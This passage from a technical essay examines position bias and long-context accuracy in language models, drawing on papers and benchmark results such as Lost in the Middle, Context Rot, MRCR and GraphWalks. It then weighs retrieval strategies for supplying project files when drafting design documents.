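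Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works this out for any number of layers. Let $M$ be the matrix of equal weights, with $M_{ij} = 1/i$ for $j \le i$ and 0 otherwise, let $I$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, and let $\alpha$ be the share that attention contributes in each layer. After $H$ layers, the contributions are the last row of

$$\big((1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha M\big)^H$$

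The last row of the table is the case $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, $H = 2$. To test the theory, Chowdhury took an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, and measured how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions affected the final vector. The predicted and measured rankings of the positions had a correlation of 0.99. The trained model had a deeper U. Its most influential position had roughly 1,000 times the influence of the least influential, compared with about 100 times before training.

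Influence in this sense is different from accuracy, and Chowdhury doesn't claim otherwise. The recent models in the October 2026 test answered almost as well when the passage was in the middle of the context as when it was at the ends, so a trained model can evidently use a passage well even where influence is low on average.

Position encoding can add to the advantage of passages near the end of the context. The causal mask alone provides little information about word order, so most models also build position into the scores. ALiBi, one such scheme, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. If the penalty is 0.5 per token and "PostgreSQL", "and" and "balancer" are three, two and one tokens back, their scores change from 2, 0 and 1 to 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The weights become 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, so "PostgreSQL" no longer gets more weight than "balancer", which is closer but less relevant.

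Many models use rotary encoding instead. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Scores tend to fall as this distance grows, according to *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Chowdhury found that rotary encoding made no difference in an untrained network, where queries and keys are random and remain just as random after a rotation. This doesn't rule out an effect in a trained network.

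*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that combines these effects. In it, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. An earlier theory left out residual connections and predicted that in a very deep network all influence would collapse onto the first token, which doesn't happen in real models. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the strength of the residual connections separately for each layer of trained models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the earlier theory.

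Neither theory proves that every transformer must favour both ends. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that every combination of the three influences produces a U-shaped pattern. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) derives further conditions that a network would have to meet, and doesn't claim that causal masking and residual connections always produce the effect.

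Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window along eight texts, so that the same words passed through every position, and measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word. In the early layers of four trained models, the last two words accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, where an even spread would give 20%. Their share rose with every layer, and in the final layer almost all of the total came from the last word. The first words mattered more in the early layers than in later ones. Scrambling the words hardly changed the pattern, so it depends little on what the text says. But ten words is a very short input, and it makes sense to rely on the last word when predicting the next one.

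### Is the bias learned?

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper is also called *Lost in the Middle*, emphasise training more. They suggest that models learn to favour the beginning and end of the context because some training text requires recall from anywhere in the input, while some mainly requires the most recent words.

To test this, they trained three small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven nouns. Models trained on the first task recalled nearly everything but tended to start with the beginning of the list. Those trained on the second did better on nouns nearer the end. When the researchers trained the models on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models were more accurate at the beginning and end of the list than in the middle. The largest of the three, a Llama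 model with a billion parameters, still recalled nearly everything.

The model's architecture also affected the result. T5, a model that reads its input in both directions without a causal mask, showed no preference for the start of the list.

The preference for the start also depended on attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the very first, that receive a large share of the attention although they carry little meaning. One common explanation is that the attention weights have to add up to 1, so when nothing relevant is available the surplus has to go somewhere. When Salvatore and colleagues disabled the layers with strong sinks, the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shape because recall got worse across the whole list. In the second task, recall of the last few nouns didn't change significantly.

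Evidence from larger models also suggests that the order of documents in training data teaches a bias. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, point out that a search engine puts the most relevant-looking results first. If training examples keep that order, the most misleading wrong documents are always near the start, so a model should learn to discount early documents. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, on the same questions and answers with the documents in different orders. The search engine's order made the model favour the end, and reversing it shifted the model's preference back towards the start.

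I think these accounts are more compatible than they seem. Chowdhury's calculation describes the bias in a network before training, and the other experiments show that training can change it. The same GPT-2 architecture recalled a whole list almost perfectly after one kind of training and failed to recall part of the middle after another. A list of 64 nouns is far easier to handle than a repository, but if training can create the bias, developers may also be able to train much of it away.

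### *Lost in the Middle*, 2023

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a known Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, they gave the model that paragraph along with the most relevant paragraphs a search program found that did not contain the answer. They then changed only the position of the answer paragraph. A response counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers.

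The table shows the models' accuracy with 20 documents and, for comparison, with no documents and with only the document that contained the answer.

| Model | No documents (%) | 1st (%) | 5th (%) | 10th (%) | 15th (%) | 20th (%) | Answer document only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
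| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

The best-known result is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did slightly worse when the answer was in the tenth or fifteenth of 20 documents than when it had no documents. But the effect of position already varied greatly between models. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 22.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 4.2 for Claude 1.3. The presence of other documents lowered Claude's accuracy more than position did, from 76.1% with the answer document alone to 60.1% at best with 19 others.

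The 20 documents together came to only about 2,950 tokens, so length was not the problem for these models. Versions of the same models with longer context windows had nearly identical curves. When 19 random Wikipedia passages replaced the misleading ones, accuracy rose, but the models still did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle.

In a simpler test, the model had to return the value for a given key from a long list of key-value pairs made of random identifiers. With 300 pairs, the lowest accuracy for the long-window version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 45.6%, while Claude 1.3 was almost perfect. When the request gave the key both before and after the list, GPT-3.5 Turbo got everything right. The causal mask may explain this, because tokens in the list can attend to the key only if it comes first. The same change made little difference to the Wikipedia questions.

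Not every model of that time had a U-shaped curve. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did better only with text at the end, while the larger versions did better with text at both ends. *HELMET* (2024) placed answers at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start.

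### The October 2026 re-test

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and put the answer document in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th place. If $e_k$ is a model's accuracy with the answer in place $k$, their measure of bias is

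$$\Delta = \max_k e_k - \min_k e_k,$$

the best position minus the worst. A model that ignored position completely would score 0, apart from chance. These are the results, in percentage points, with the models answering directly instead of reasoning first:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
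| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Most of the curves were still U-shaped, but much shallower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

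Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model clearly has more bias than the rest, but size explains very little among the other seven. DeepSeek-V4 has the same average as Qwen3-8B, which is about 200 times smaller, and GPT-5.2 may do better for reasons other than size.

Some of a two-point gap is probably chance. With 500 questions, 2.1 points is only 10 or 11 answers. Suppose position had no systematic effect, but rearranging the documents made the answers to 50 of the questions right or wrong at random. The number of correct answers among those 50 would vary between positions with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} \approx 3.5$. The best of five positions would then beat the worst by about 8 answers on average, or 1.6 points. GPT-5.2's result in English is therefore hard to distinguish from no bias, although chance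 wouldn't give most of the models the same U-shaped pattern.

The average gap was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. A team that keeps its documents in a language other than English might see somewhat more bias, but this depends on the model, since in Arabic DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points and GPT-5.2 only 1.2.

When Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with reasoning switched on, so that the models wrote out a long chain of thought before answering, accuracy became more even across positions. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of them and had not picked out the most relevant document in 27.7%. The improvement on the remaining third had no clear explanation. Reasoning takes more time and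 computing power, but many current models do it anyway, so a team using one may already have this benefit.

The order of short options can matter more than the order of documents. In a separate multiple-choice test, Li and colleagues put every correct answer under the same letter, did this for each of the four letters, and compared the results. GPT-5.2, prompted to think step by step, had a gap between letters of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4 had gaps of 1.5 and 2.2. An engineer who lists four data stores and asks a model to choose one could run into this bias, and could easily check for it by asking again with the list in a different order.

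### From 20 documents to a design document

The fall from 22 points to 2 may be partly due to an easier test. Li and colleagues took their questions from a different collection and filled the other 19 places with random documents from it, which should be easier to dismiss than the misleading documents used in 2023. They didn't run GPT-3.5 Turbo on the new questions, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from the models. They also didn't test the flagship models of late 2026.

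Context length is a bigger gap in the evidence. The 20 documents in the 2023 test would fill 0.3% of a million-token window. The re-test follows the same design, so we can infer almost nothing from it about a window full of source code. Accuracy at hundreds of thousands of tokens needs to be tested separately.

Drafting a document also differs from answering one question because the request may give the model fewer clues about which passages are relevant. A question such as "Which header identifies a client?" contains words that help to pick out the right passage. A request to design rate limiting for Tidetable doesn't mention data stores, yet the draft will be wrong if the model overlooks `adr-004.md`, which rules out Redis.

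A draft also needs many facts, and small gaps add up. Suppose it depends on 30 facts, and the model uses each one correctly with a probability of 95% from a good position and 93% from a bad one. If the facts are independent, the chance of getting all 30 right is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\% \quad \text{or} \quad 0.93^{30} \approx 11\%$$

The average number of mistakes rises only from 1.5 to 2.1, so a reviewer might not notice any difference in a single draft. But a team would get a draft without mistakes about half as often. The probabilities behind these figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the two-point gap from the re-test carries over to drafting.

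### Two remedies from 2026

Ma and colleagues tried to remove the bias through training. Each training example contains a question, the document with the answer and 19 misleading ones, all in random order so that the model can't use position to find the answer. The model first answers the question from the right document alone, and training then teaches it to give the same answer when it reads all 20. The method leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.25% of the model's size for Vicuna-7B. Training on 2,287 examples took 51 minutes on one graphics processor.

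Lv and colleagues changed the rotary encoding without changing the model's weights. They divide every position by a factor between 1 and 2, so with a factor of 1.5, a passage 900 tokens back is scored as if it were 600 tokens back. This weakens the advantage of recent text. Each layer has its own factor. A search program finds a good set of factors by testing combinations on 200 examples, which takes three to four hours on four processors. After that, the model runs as fast as before.

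Both groups tested with 20 documents:

| Model | Start (%) | One quarter (%) | Middle (%) | Three quarters (%) | End (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
| After training on shuffled documents | 58.4 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 63.0 |
| With a scaling factor for each layer | 69.6 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |

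The two pairs of rows come from different models and scoring methods, so they don't show which remedy is better. The gap between the best and worst positions can also be misleading. Training raised Vicuna's average by 8.7 points and its worst position by 7.1, but the gap grew from 12.2 points to 15.5 because the score for passages at the end rose so much. A team would still prefer the trained model, unless its key document always came first. When the prompt asked for a short answer, the same kind of training cut the gap from 15.9 points to 8.0.

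Ma and colleagues improved both the average score and the score at the worst position for all six models they tried, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Much of the improvement seems to come from shuffling the documents. Ordinary training on the correct answers, with the documents in random order, gave Vicuna an average of 64.6% and a score of 62.2% at the worst position. However, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5 points on a general test of long inputs.

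*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by an automated research system on a method that moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the input before the model answers. Adjusting the attention scores for position before sorting made no difference for one older model based on Llama 2. For another, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%, but sorting the documents five times without the adjustment reached 70.7%.

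Both remedies in the table require access to a model's internals. A team that runs an open model on its own machines could apply them, but one that uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through the developer's service can't change the weights or the encoding this way and has to rely on what the developer has already done.

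## How accuracy changes as the context gets longer

The position tests used inputs of about 3,000 tokens. A team that supplies a whole repository may send a hundred times as much, and how well a model copes with that depends on what the draft needs from the material. For a document about Tidetable, a model might have to do any of these things:

- Find a stated fact. The request asks which header carries the client's key, and `api.md` has a line with both words in it.
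- Find a fact that shares no words with the request. The request asks whether the service survives a hardware failure. `deploy.yaml` doesn't mention failures, but it lists two copies of the web server.
- Combine many facts. The request asks what would have to change if the team renamed the client's key, and every file that uses the key holds part of the answer.

Each of these needs its own test, because a model can be nearly perfect at one and poor at another.

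### Needle tests

A needle test measures how well a model finds a single fact. It works like this:

1. The tester takes a long text, called the haystack, that has nothing to do with the question.
2. The tester inserts one sentence, the needle, that answers the question.
3. The model reads everything and answers.
4. The tester repeats this with longer haystacks and with the needle at different depths.

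By mid-2025, leading models scored almost perfectly on the standard needle-in-a-haystack test, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). But in that test the question and the needle (the text the model has to find) share most of their words, so a model can succeed by matching words.

NoLiMa, another needle test from 2025, removes the words shared by the question and the needle. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, a model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores fall markedly as the input grows, but the cause is harder to identify. Chroma points out that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs require outside knowledge of this kind, so the test measures that knowledge as well as the ability to find the needle.

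### *Context Rot*, July 2025

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The company makes a database for retrieval, so it benefits commercially if people believe that long inputs work badly, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

The main experiment changed only the amount of irrelevant text. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some closer to its wording than others, and designed them all to require no outside knowledge. They measured closeness by turning the needle and the question into vectors with five different models and averaging the similarities. Before inserting a needle, they found and read the ten passages in the haystack most similar to the question, to make sure that no other sentence answered it. They then put each needle into haystacks of eight lengths, at 11 positions in each.

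With short inputs, the better models found even needles worded quite differently from the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell, and fell faster for those needles. The question and the needle were the same at every length, so the difficulty of the pair can't explain the decline. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test.

A distractor is a passage on the same subject as the needle that doesn't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate, and the needle said it was to write every week. The distractors gave:

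- the best advice from a college professor,
- the *worst* advice from the classmate,
- the best advice from a classmate in high school, and
- advice from the college classmate that the speaker no longer thought was the best.

A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. The effect grew with the length of the input, and some distractors reduced accuracy more than others. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. In a design document, a missing answer is much easier to deal with because a reviewer can see the gap.

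Project files contain many distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer but are not it. Tidetable might have one timeout for its database, another for its load balancer and a third in an unused example. The usual needle test, which hides a fact among unrelated essays, is therefore easier than finding a fact in a repository.

All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the filler essays at random than when they left the essays in their natural order. This is hard to explain, because one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. If the result carries over to technical documents, tests with shuffled filler overstate how well models do with real specifications, which are coherent.

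### When the needed text is there and the model still fails

Chroma also used 306 questions about long chat histories from a test called LongMemEval. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions, but a gap remained.

Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the history didn't include the dates, but they were there. A model drafting a design document could make the same mistake by listing a question as open when `adr-004.md` already records the decision.

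This comparison changes more than length, because the full histories also contain distractors and the model has to work out which parts matter. The short version depended on people who already knew which passages were relevant, and a team about to write a new document usually doesn't know that.

In the last experiment, the model had to copy a text instead of searching it. Each text was 25 to 10,000 words long and repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. Every model tested became less accurate as the texts got longer, and some wrote text that was not in the input. Qwen3-8B, for example, stopped partway through copying a 5,000-word text and wrote that it needed to "chill out". The output grew along with the input, so the decline may come from writing a long text as much as from reading one, and a model drafting a long document does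 both.

Chroma doesn't explain why length does harm, but the attention formula suggests one possible cause. Suppose the token a model needs has a score of 8 and each of $n$ other tokens has a score of 0. The needed token's share of the attention is

$$a = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + n}$$

The share is about 50% with 3,000 other tokens and about 1% with 300,000. Bringing it back to 50% would require the score to rise to $\ln 300{,}000 \approx 12.6$. This is only a sketch, because real models have many layers and many sets of queries and keys. Still, a hundred times more text requires a score only a little over 50% higher, which seems achievable with better training. A distractor, by contrast, can be a problem even in a short input, because it gets as much attention as the needle if its score is as high.

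### MRCR: one of eight near-identical items

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, builds the distractors into the test:

1. The tester generates a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing and a model supplies them.
2. One of the requests, say "write a poem about tides", occurs eight times, and each time the reply is a different poem.
3. At the end, the user asks for the fifth poem about tides, word for word.
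4. A program compares the model's answer with the correct poem and gives a score for how closely the two texts match.

Word matching finds all eight poems but can't identify the fifth. The model has to track their order and then copy the fifth exactly. A model that copied one of the eight at random would be exactly right 12.5% of the time, and would get partial credit when the wrong poem resembled the right one.

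The first three scores in the table come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 blog post. The last two come from OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI left the long-context cells for Claude and Gemini blank.

| Model | Input length (tokens) | Eight-item MRCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 |
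| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

OpenAI's best score in the longest range rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months. Willison thinks the company may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs, which seems right for this kind of task. Gemini 3 Pro had a million-token window but did little better than choosing at random among the eight poems.

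MRCR also isolates the effect of length fairly well, because the number of matching poems stays at eight while the rest of the conversation grows. For inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. In the next longer range, Sol's score fell by almost 18 points and Astra's by less than four. Sol was OpenAI's leading model until September, so a strong model in 2026 could still lose considerable accuracy when the input roughly doubled.

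### GraphWalks: following links through a long list

In MRCR the whole answer is in one place. GraphWalks makes the model combine items from all over the input. It fills the context with a list of one-way links between items whose names are meaningless strings of letters and digits. This is a tiny example with shortened names:

- `a4` → `7c`
- `a4` → `e1`
- `7c` → `90`
- `e1` → `90`
- `e1` → `b2`

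In one type of question, the model has to find an item's parents, which are the items that link to it. The parents of `90` are `7c` and `e1`. To be sure of finding them all, the model has to check every line of the list, but it can check each line separately. Engineers have the same problem when they need to find every function that calls the one they are changing.

The other type asks for a breadth-first search, such as finding the items exactly two steps from `a4`. The first step leads to `7c` and `e1`, and the second leads from those to `90` and `b2`. The model needs the results of the first step before it can look for the second, so an early mistake carries over into everything after it. A model would need this kind of search to work out which parts of Tidetable a change to the key format would eventually affect.

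The score is F1, which SWD-Bench also uses for its lists of files. If ten items are correct and the model lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, the score is $2 \times 8 / (10 + 10) = 0.8$.

Anthropic published these results in June 2026 in the Claude Mythos 5 system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. Mythos 5 is the restricted-access counterpart of Claude Fable 5.

| Question and input length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
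|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Search, 1 million | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 was close to perfect on the parents task. In four of its five runs, it missed only one item in one problem. It still did well at a million tokens, while Opus 4.8 scored 16 points lower than it had at 256,000. On the search task, every model's score fell by at least 11 points between the two lengths.

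Part of that loss occurs because the GraphWalks task gets harder as the input grows, which Chroma criticises. A longer input contains a bigger network of links, so the fall from 91.1 to 79.4 is a poor measure of what irrelevant text alone would do. But it may be closer to a team's real situation, because a larger repository also has more connections to follow.

The comparison between companies is less reliable. Anthropic reworded the search question and changed how it scored problems whose correct answer is an empty list, but it took the GPT-5.5 figures from OpenAI's announcement. Customers also can't repeat the longest test, because the problems in the million-token set exceed the million-token limit of Anthropic's public service.

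### Which findings from 2025 newer models have overtaken

All the models tested in *Context Rot* now have successors, and its result on distractors is the most outdated. In MRCR, where the input contains seven near-copies of the correct item, GPT-6 Astra reproduced the correct one almost every time, even in inputs of over half a million tokens. The distractors in *Context Rot*, four sentences about writing advice, probably wouldn't reduce its accuracy much.

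The result on wording is harder to judge from the newer scores. An MRCR question names the poem in the same words as the original request, and a GraphWalks question gives the exact name of the starting item. Neither test requires a model to connect two copies of a server with surviving a failure. A model could therefore score very well on both and still overlook a relevant passage worded differently from the question.

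Length itself still lowered accuracy in 2026, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 show, but accuracy started much higher and the drop came at much greater lengths. *Context Rot* found clear losses on questions about 113,000 tokens of chat. By the next summer, Mythos 5 could list an item's parents in more than twice as much text almost without error.

These scores are for models at least one version behind the newest. The newest models have million-token windows, but a window's size doesn't show how accurately a model uses the text in it. Gemini 3 Pro's 24.5% score is also a poor basis for predicting how Gemini 4 would do, because OpenAI's models improved quickly on the same test.

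### Long code and long documents

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September no longer report GraphWalks, and their only long-context test is ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The agent can run the program but can't see its original source code. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite, and more than 247,000 hidden tests check the results. Anthropic left out 34 tasks whose original programs failed too many of the tests.

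On the remaining 166, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. In the July report, Anthropic had Opus 5 work on each program for five rounds, starting each round with an empty context of up to a million tokens and the code it had written so far. Its score rose from 83% after the first round to 93% after the fifth. The fresh context may have helped, but so may the extra working time.

Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because the tasks resemble real work and some of them fill the whole context window. But the published score averages long and short tasks, so it can't show whether accuracy falls as the context gets longer. An agent that misses a line in the documentation can also discover its mistake by running the original program, whereas a model writing a design for a feature that doesn't exist yet has no program to check against.

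Long sessions can fill even a million-token window. The software around the model then usually replaces the earlier text with a summary, and OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. A design document's section on alternatives may require that kind of detail. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding tool Codex can instead keep notes and search the earlier text for details.

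Several tests of professional work also require a model to draw on many documents. These are results for Fable 5.1, all from the Anthropic report of September:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Emails, templates and case files for 1,235 legal tasks | Met 90.8% of the criteria |
| GDP.pdf | Dense professional documents, such as dosage tables and contracts | Met 85.4% of the criteria, without tools |
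| OfficeQA | A large collection of US Treasury bulletins | Answered 80.2% of the questions correctly |
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week projects with thousands of source files | Met 61.5% of the criteria |

AA-Briefcase seems most similar to writing a design document for a large project, and its score is the lowest. The number of files may not be the cause, because the tests also differ in difficulty and in how strictly they are marked. A model can also find every relevant passage and still fail a criterion by misjudging the law or making a calculation error.

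Small changes in the test set-up also affect accuracy. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a harder selection of the Treasury questions, when it received the documents as extracted text. The closely related Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the test, had it read the same kind of documents as images. A team with specifications in scanned PDFs might therefore gain more from converting them to text than from switching to a slightly better model.

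### A draft that rests on 40 facts

A needle test measures retrieval of one fact, but a design document can easily depend on 40, including names, limits, data formats and earlier decisions. If a model uses each fact correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are right is $p^{40}$, and the average number of mistakes is $40(1-p)$.

| Assumed accuracy per fact | All 40 right (%) | Average number of mistakes |
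|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 96 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 67 | 0.4 |
| 0.96 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 4 |

When accuracy per fact falls from 0.99 to 0.96, the share of flawless drafts falls from two in three to one in five. To write 95 flawless drafts out of 100, a model would need an accuracy of $0.95^{1/40} \approx 0.9987$ per fact, or about one mistake in 780 facts.

An MRCR score is an average of how closely texts match, so GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% could come from a few completely wrong poems or from small slips in many. A GraphWalks score of 79.4 doesn't mean that the model got 79.4% of the problems right. Neither score is the probability of using one fact correctly, so it would be a mistake to insert 96.3% for $p$ and conclude that about 22% of drafts will be flawless.

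Drafting can be easier than these tasks because most requests contain far fewer than 512,000 tokens, an important fact often occurs in several files, and a good guess is sometimes right. It can also be harder because a request for a design document, unlike an MRCR question, doesn't specify exactly what to find.

Independence is a doubtful assumption too. Suppose the 40 facts come from five files, with eight facts in each, and the model either uses a file properly or overlooks it entirely. If it overlooks each file with probability 0.04, the accuracy per fact is still 0.96 and the average number of mistakes is still 1.6. But the chance of a flawless draft is now

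$$0.96^5 \approx 82\%$$

instead of 20%. When such a draft does fail, it gets at least eight facts wrong at once, which a reviewer would probably notice sooner than a single wrong timeout.

The same effect appears in results from the Legal Agent Benchmark, whose tasks have between 23 and 194 criteria each, with a median of 56. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria and met every criterion in 19.09% of the tasks. If each criterion had the same independent chance of success, the model would meet every criterion only $0.9081^{23} \approx 11\%$ of the time even on the tasks with the fewest criteria, and about 0.5% of the time on a task with 56. The actual rate is far higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

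A model that met nine in ten criteria still failed at least one in four out of five legal tasks. A team can't work out its own error rate from these figures, but it can measure it. It can list the facts that a past design document depended on, have the model write the document again several times from the material available when the original was written, and count both the wrong facts and the drafts that contain any.

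## Choosing, ordering and paying for the material supplied

Current models can read half a million tokens in one request, but they still make mistakes with long inputs, and every token costs money. A team therefore has to decide how much of its project to send and how to send it. The table lists four common methods, and its last column gives a judgement of each based on the experiments below.

| Method | What happens | What the model can miss | Documents it suits |
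|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything | The request contains every file | Details in a very long input, and anything that doesn't fit | Overviews and subjects that touch many parts of a project that fits in the window |
| Retrieve by similarity | A program splits the files into passages, turns each into a vector and supplies those closest to the request | Passages worded differently from the request, and code on the other side of a split | Documents about one feature in a fairly stable code base |
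| Agent search | The model lists folders, searches for words and opens files until it has enough | Files it sees no reason to open | Documents that follow behaviour from file to file, and code that changes every day |
| Prepared summaries | The model reads short descriptions written earlier, and may then open the originals | Details that the descriptions omit | Overviews of systems too large for one request |

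Tidetable's document on rate limiting depends on `adr-004.md`, which rules out a second data store. Full loading always includes that file. Retrieval includes it only if the file, a record about removing Redis, scores as similar to a request about rate limits. An agent can find it by opening the folder of decision records or searching for "Redis". A prepared index helps if its entry for the file reads "no data store besides PostgreSQL", but probably not if it reads "database decision".

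### Documentation: an agent with and without an index

*Context-as-AI-Service* (Gawde, Repantis and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on documentation for a Meta software development kit with about 200 source files. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could read files, search for keywords and jump to the definition of a name. In a second condition, it could also query an index of the code, tests, examples and documentation.

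The first task was to improve the comments in a 900-line file. The agent wrote the same five missing comments with and without the index. With the index, it also found two wrong comments and two that were too vague. One of the wrong comments implied that a method removes an object immediately, but code in another file delays the removal until the next processing cycle. The second task was to check a tutorial. The agent made four more findings with the index than without it, including a file path that would have failed when a reader ran the example.

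The index also saved time and input. On the tutorial, the average time fell from 17.2 to 11.4 minutes and the input from 112,300 to 76,800 tokens. But the researchers were testing their own tool on a single product, and they decided which findings counted. The agent with the index also reviewed the tutorial after it had been through the other pipeline, so the extra review may explain part of the improvement.

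This index combines a keyword search with a search by vectors. It merges the two ranked lists by giving each passage $d$ the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{k + r_i(d)}$$

where $r_i(d)$ is the passage's rank in list $i$ and $k$ is a constant, often 60. If `adr-004.md` comes third in the keyword list and twentieth in the vector list, it scores $1/63 + 1/80 \approx 0.028$. A passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores only $1/61 \approx 0.016$.

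*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), a test of finding the code files needed for a task, found that no single search method was best throughout, but a simple combination of methods improved the ranking on three types of task. It also tested whether a low score for the top result indicates that the repository contains nothing relevant. Every cut-off tried made the results worse, so a team shouldn't read a low score as proof that no earlier decision exists.

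A separate search step can also lose information. In SWD-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that RepoAgent, which puts related code straight into the prompt, produced better documentation than DocAgent, which relies on a search agent.

### Code: the whole repository or an agent

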